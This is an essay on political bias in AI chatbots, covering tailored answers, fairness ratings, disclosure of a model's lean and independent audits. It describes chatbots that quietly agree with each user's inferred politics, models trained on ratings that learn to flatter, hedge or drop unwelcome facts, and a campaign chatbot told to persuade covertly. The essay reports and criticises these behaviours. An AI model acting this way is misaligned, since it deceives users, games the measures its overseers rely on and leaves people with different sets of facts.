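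A chatbot can also refuse only the recommendation and still explain the candidates' positions. This keeps most of the useful information and avoids the answer most likely to look partisan.

Few openly defend adapting a chatbot's content to the user's politics. OpenAI defends letting users adjust ChatGPT's tone and adds that these controls "don't change the facts". But it can be hard to change tone without changing content. When Feroz and Kunst had a model debias news headlines, its softer wording for "license to discriminate" turned the headline's own claim into a report of other people's opinion.

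Timoneda explains why a company might be tempted to adapt its chatbot's answers to each user anyway. A direct answer on abortion can end up quoted as the company's position, and a refusal is unhelpful. Agreeing with each user avoids both problems, but it may look like manipulation if people notice. They seldom will, because the difference shows only when conversations with different users are compared. All six systems in Timoneda's test agreed with users about pineapple on pizza, so if a system holds back on abortion, it isn't because it can't adapt.

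One option is to declare a lean openly, as Gab, the maker of Arya, does. This can be honest, and it does not necessarily repel every opponent. Stray and colleagues note that mediators with close ties to one side of a conflict are sometimes effective, and they suggest that an openly aligned AI might also win broad trust. But the AI's answers have to match the declared lean, and Truth Search's answers did not match its conservative image.

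Users can't check a chatbot's fairness from their own conversations, which is the case for publishing its rules and allowing outside tests. Published rules alone leave gaps. Timoneda examined OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's account of even-handedness in July 2026, and neither stated how a model should treat a user whose politics it had inferred. Outsiders also can't usually tell whether an answer reflects training, a system prompt or a filter.

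### Why perceived slant is a poor sole target

A company could ask users whether answers seem fair and train its model to raise those ratings. To see how this could go wrong, suppose a city is voting on whether to charge drivers for entering the centre. One hundred supporters and 100 opponents each ask a chatbot about the charge, and it gives every user six true, relevant facts.

| | Flattering chatbot | Balanced chatbot | One-sided chatbot |
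|---|---|---|---|
| Facts given to supporters | 6 for, 0 against | 3 for, 3 against | 6 for, 0 against |
| Facts given to opponents | 0 for, 6 against | 3 for, 3 against | 6 for, 0 against |
| Supporters who call the answer fair | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Opponents who call the answer fair | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Shared facts | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The last row comes from a simple formula:

shared facts = facts that both groups receive ÷ facts that either group receives

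Of the 12 facts the flattering chatbot gave, none reached both supporters and opponents, while all 6 of the balanced chatbot's facts reached both. Supporters who used the flattering chatbot read that the charge would cut traffic and pay for buses, and opponents read that it would hurt shops and poorer drivers. If they meet to discuss the vote, they will be relying on different facts, and each side will think its own came from a fair source.

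A company that trained only on fairness ratings couldn't distinguish a flattering chatbot from a balanced one. If flattery scored even one point higher, training would push the model towards it. Real ratings could easily be that close. In a study by Stray and colleagues, readers rated a balanced answer at most 2% less fair, on average, than an argument for their own side, and participants in other experiments considered agreeable chatbots unbiased.

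Timoneda connects this problem to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Past a certain point, training a model on people's judgements makes its answers worse by the standard those judgements were supposed to capture. On political topics, a model could improve its ratings by learning to agree with readers, to hedge or to leave out whatever annoys them.

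One safeguard is to have people on both sides rate the same answer, as Stray and colleagues did. An opponent of the charge who read the flattering chatbot's answer to a supporter would probably call it unfair. But this tests only the answers the company shows both groups. A model could pass and still flatter users once it learned their politics, so the company would also need to compare the model's answers to different people.

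Equal approval from both political sides would not guarantee accuracy, since both might prefer an answer that left out a fact neither wanted to hear. Stray and colleagues hope that readers would give lower ratings to misleading arguments. That remains untested, though they cite research in which political motives helped volunteers check facts.

### Why a developer still needs users' ratings

The one-sided chatbot in the example gives everyone the same facts, so it would get a perfect score if it were checked only for consistency. Its one-sidedness shows up in opponents' ratings. A company that ignored those ratings because users are biased would have to rely on its own opinion of what is fair, and its staff and models may have the same political lean that users are complaining about.

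In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall argues that contested political questions have no objectively correct answer to measure bias against, so he would use the public's ratings to guide how models answer by default. Simulated users are not yet an adequate substitute for real people. In Feroz and Kunst's second study, the rewriting reduced perceived bias among real readers by 0.16 on a standardised scale, while five additional models predicted reductions of 0.30 to 0.58, roughly two to four times as much.

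User ratings are most useful for deciding which answers to review. If conservatives rate a chatbot's answers on healthcare much lower than liberals do, the company can check whether the answers omit a serious conservative argument. If they do, it should add the argument. If the low ratings instead come from a well-established fact that many conservatives dislike, it should keep the fact and perhaps explain the evidence better. The ratings might then stay low, and a company that had promised to equalise them would be tempted to remove the fact.

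Certain design changes earn trust by improving a chatbot's answers, while others only manage users' impressions. Adding a missing argument makes an answer a better guide even if nobody notices, but adding "this is a complex issue" may only make it sound more careful. A company can ask whether users would trust the chatbot more or less if they could see a change and the reason for it. Most people would welcome the missing argument, but few would be pleased to learn that the chatbot had chosen its facts to suit them.

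### When a lean remains

Even a careful developer may end up with a model that leans slightly to one side on some political topics. If the developer says nothing about the lean and lets the model's calm tone suggest neutrality, the lean might become more influential. In the experiment on ranked-choice voting, people who believed that machines are objective were more susceptible to slanted information. A developer should therefore want its model to seem only as neutral as its answers are.

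Hiding a political lean could also bring legal trouble. The US Federal Trade Commission has suggested that companies may distort their models' outputs to serve "undisclosed ideological objectives", though AEI's *Chilling Political Dissent* calls this premise speculative. For models that federal agencies buy, the White House's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells developers not to intentionally encode partisan judgements unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. That exception gives vendors a reason to disclose a deliberate lean. The rule doesn't seem to cover a lean picked up accidentally in training.

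Developers have reason to be wary of disclosure. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr let people read a campaign chatbot's instructions, the chatbot lost about half its influence, and people felt about 5 points colder towards it on a 100-point scale. Participants also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, although they were not significantly angrier. But this chatbot had instructions to persuade people and conceal that it was doing so. A company that disclosed a modest, unintended lean would be admitting to much less, and might therefore lose less trust.

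The wording of a label about political lean probably matters. A label that says only "this model leans left" resembles the warnings in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, which made people resist arguments without helping them tell good ones from bad. A company could instead give users something to act on, by reporting that its chatbot's answers on gun control gave more space to the case for stricter laws in its latest tests and suggesting that users ask for the strongest case against such laws. Neither experiment tested such a specific notice, so its effect on trust is uncertain.

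Critics would certainly quote a company's description of its chatbot's political lean. But outsiders can already test chatbots and publish the results, as the Washington Post did, so silence protects a company only until the next test. A company that has already described the lean, and what it is doing about it, is in a better position than one that has just denied it. Users also need some assurance that the description is true. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a disclosure depends on what the company reports, and they argue for making disclosures binding and open to audit.

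### One trusted model or many partisan ones

If people on both sides trusted the same chatbot, they could at least start an argument from the same facts. Stray and colleagues prefer this to conflicting sources that hostile groups trust separately. They consider having several widely trusted models an essential public good, though they also see a place for AI built for advocacy. Brookings opposes building conservative alternatives to liberal-leaning chatbots because it expects them to polarise people further.

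The main objection is that such trust gives a few companies great power. Timoneda warns that whoever controls a system's political behaviour can change it without notice, and that nobody outside the company currently checks its political content. Unlike newspaper readers, who can all see the same editorial and complain about it, chatbot users can't see one another's answers, so a mistake or a deliberate change could reach millions of people before anyone noticed.

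Partisan models would reduce that power. Hall finds the idea attractive because "it lowers the stakes" and no single company would seem to be dictating values to everyone. His account of American newspaper history gives some support to both sides of this dispute, because competition can produce neutral sources as well as partisan ones. Most urban dailies were once openly partisan, but as printing became cheaper and journalism more professional, papers also began to compete by offering neutral facts. Social media has recently moved the other way, with Bluesky attracting progressives and Truth Social attracting Trump's supporters.

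In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) warns that if most AI systems lean the same way, people's views could become more alike, or the public could split into those who treat AI as an authority and those who see it as a tool of ideological control. If systems lean in different directions, users may choose the ones that agree with them and encounter other views less often. Rozado recommends that developers keep their systems factually accurate and neutral between lawful views about values.

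Polls in 2026 found that Republicans trusted AI slightly more than Democrats did, even though researchers have found that most models lean left. The partisan split one might expect from that lean has not yet appeared, and echo chambers may be a more immediate danger. Rozado notes that developers can give a model a political lean through fairly cheap extra training, and people in Rathje and colleagues' experiments chose chatbots that agreed with them.

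An alternative to both a single model and many partisan ones is for several independent companies to each offer a balanced model. This would divide the power without giving each party its own version of the facts. Sweden already has something close to this, since Chalmers University of Technology found that five of six models usually stayed near the middle of the country's politics. Competition would protect users less if the models had learned the same political lean from similar training data. People would also have to be willing to switch, and most Americans who use a chatbot use ChatGPT.

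### Who should do the testing

Hall wants independent organisations to develop shared tests, certify methods and verify what companies say about their models. They would check whether a company clearly explains how it separates settled facts from open questions, but wouldn't dictate which are which. He opposes letting a narrow group of experts decide what counts as truth. Rozado calls for independent platforms that monitor bias and publish the results.

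Hall also thinks the evaluators should be independent of government, and that officials can set ground rules but shouldn't judge particular answers. But federal agencies may learn more than the public does. According to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025), they can ask vendors for system prompts and the results of bias tests.

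Anthropic came closest to accepting an outside evaluation of its model's political behaviour in April 2026, when it announced a review of how its models handle free expression, including political conversations. It was working on the review with the Collective Intelligence Project, the Future of Free Speech and the Foundation for American Innovation. Anthropic didn't say in the announcement whether the groups would be free to publish their findings.

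Within two weeks, the conservative news site The Daily Signal had questioned the reviewers' independence. Lucas reported that all three had links to left-leaning donors or activists, although the Foundation for American Innovation is a centre-right think tank that also has conservative funders. Its president replied that no single funder provides more than 10% of its revenue. People can evidently judge an evaluator by its connections, just as they judge a chatbot by its owner. An academic study by Stray and colleagues, which tested Google's Gemini among other models, also had some funding from a Google research programme. Evaluators can't remove every connection, but they can publish their questions, answers and scoring so that sceptics can repeat the test.

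Other companies showed less interest. In May, Forum AI tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok on more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, and that nearly 36% contained a factual error. The 90% figure combines three kinds of failure, so it doesn't show how often the answers favoured a party. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), Anthropic asked to see the underlying data and the other three companies didn't comment. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* reports that when the Associated Press asked several AI companies about the Oversight Board's findings, none replied immediately.

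Forum AI's method also shows that independent evaluations still depend on who judges the answers. Its AI grader, according to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, assesses answers as a bipartisan group of experts would. Experts are well placed to find factual errors and poor sources, but to establish whether ordinary conservatives and liberals would find an answer fair, evaluators have to ask them.

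Tests can also rank the same companies very differently. Rozado combined four measures, including how closely a model's language matched that of each party in Congress, and ranked an early Grok as the second least biased of 20 models and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the second most biased. Later in 2025, people who rated answers without knowing their source put Grok furthest left and Gemini closest to neutral. The Future of Free Speech ranked Grok 4 highest, but for its willingness to handle controversial requests rather than its balance. Some of the disagreement comes from testing newer versions of the models, but a company could still cite whichever test ranked it best.

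Outsiders would need to repeat their tests with every major release, using simulated users with different politics. Timoneda found that Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. Grok's average position barely changed, so a test that measured only the average would have missed the change in whom it accommodated.
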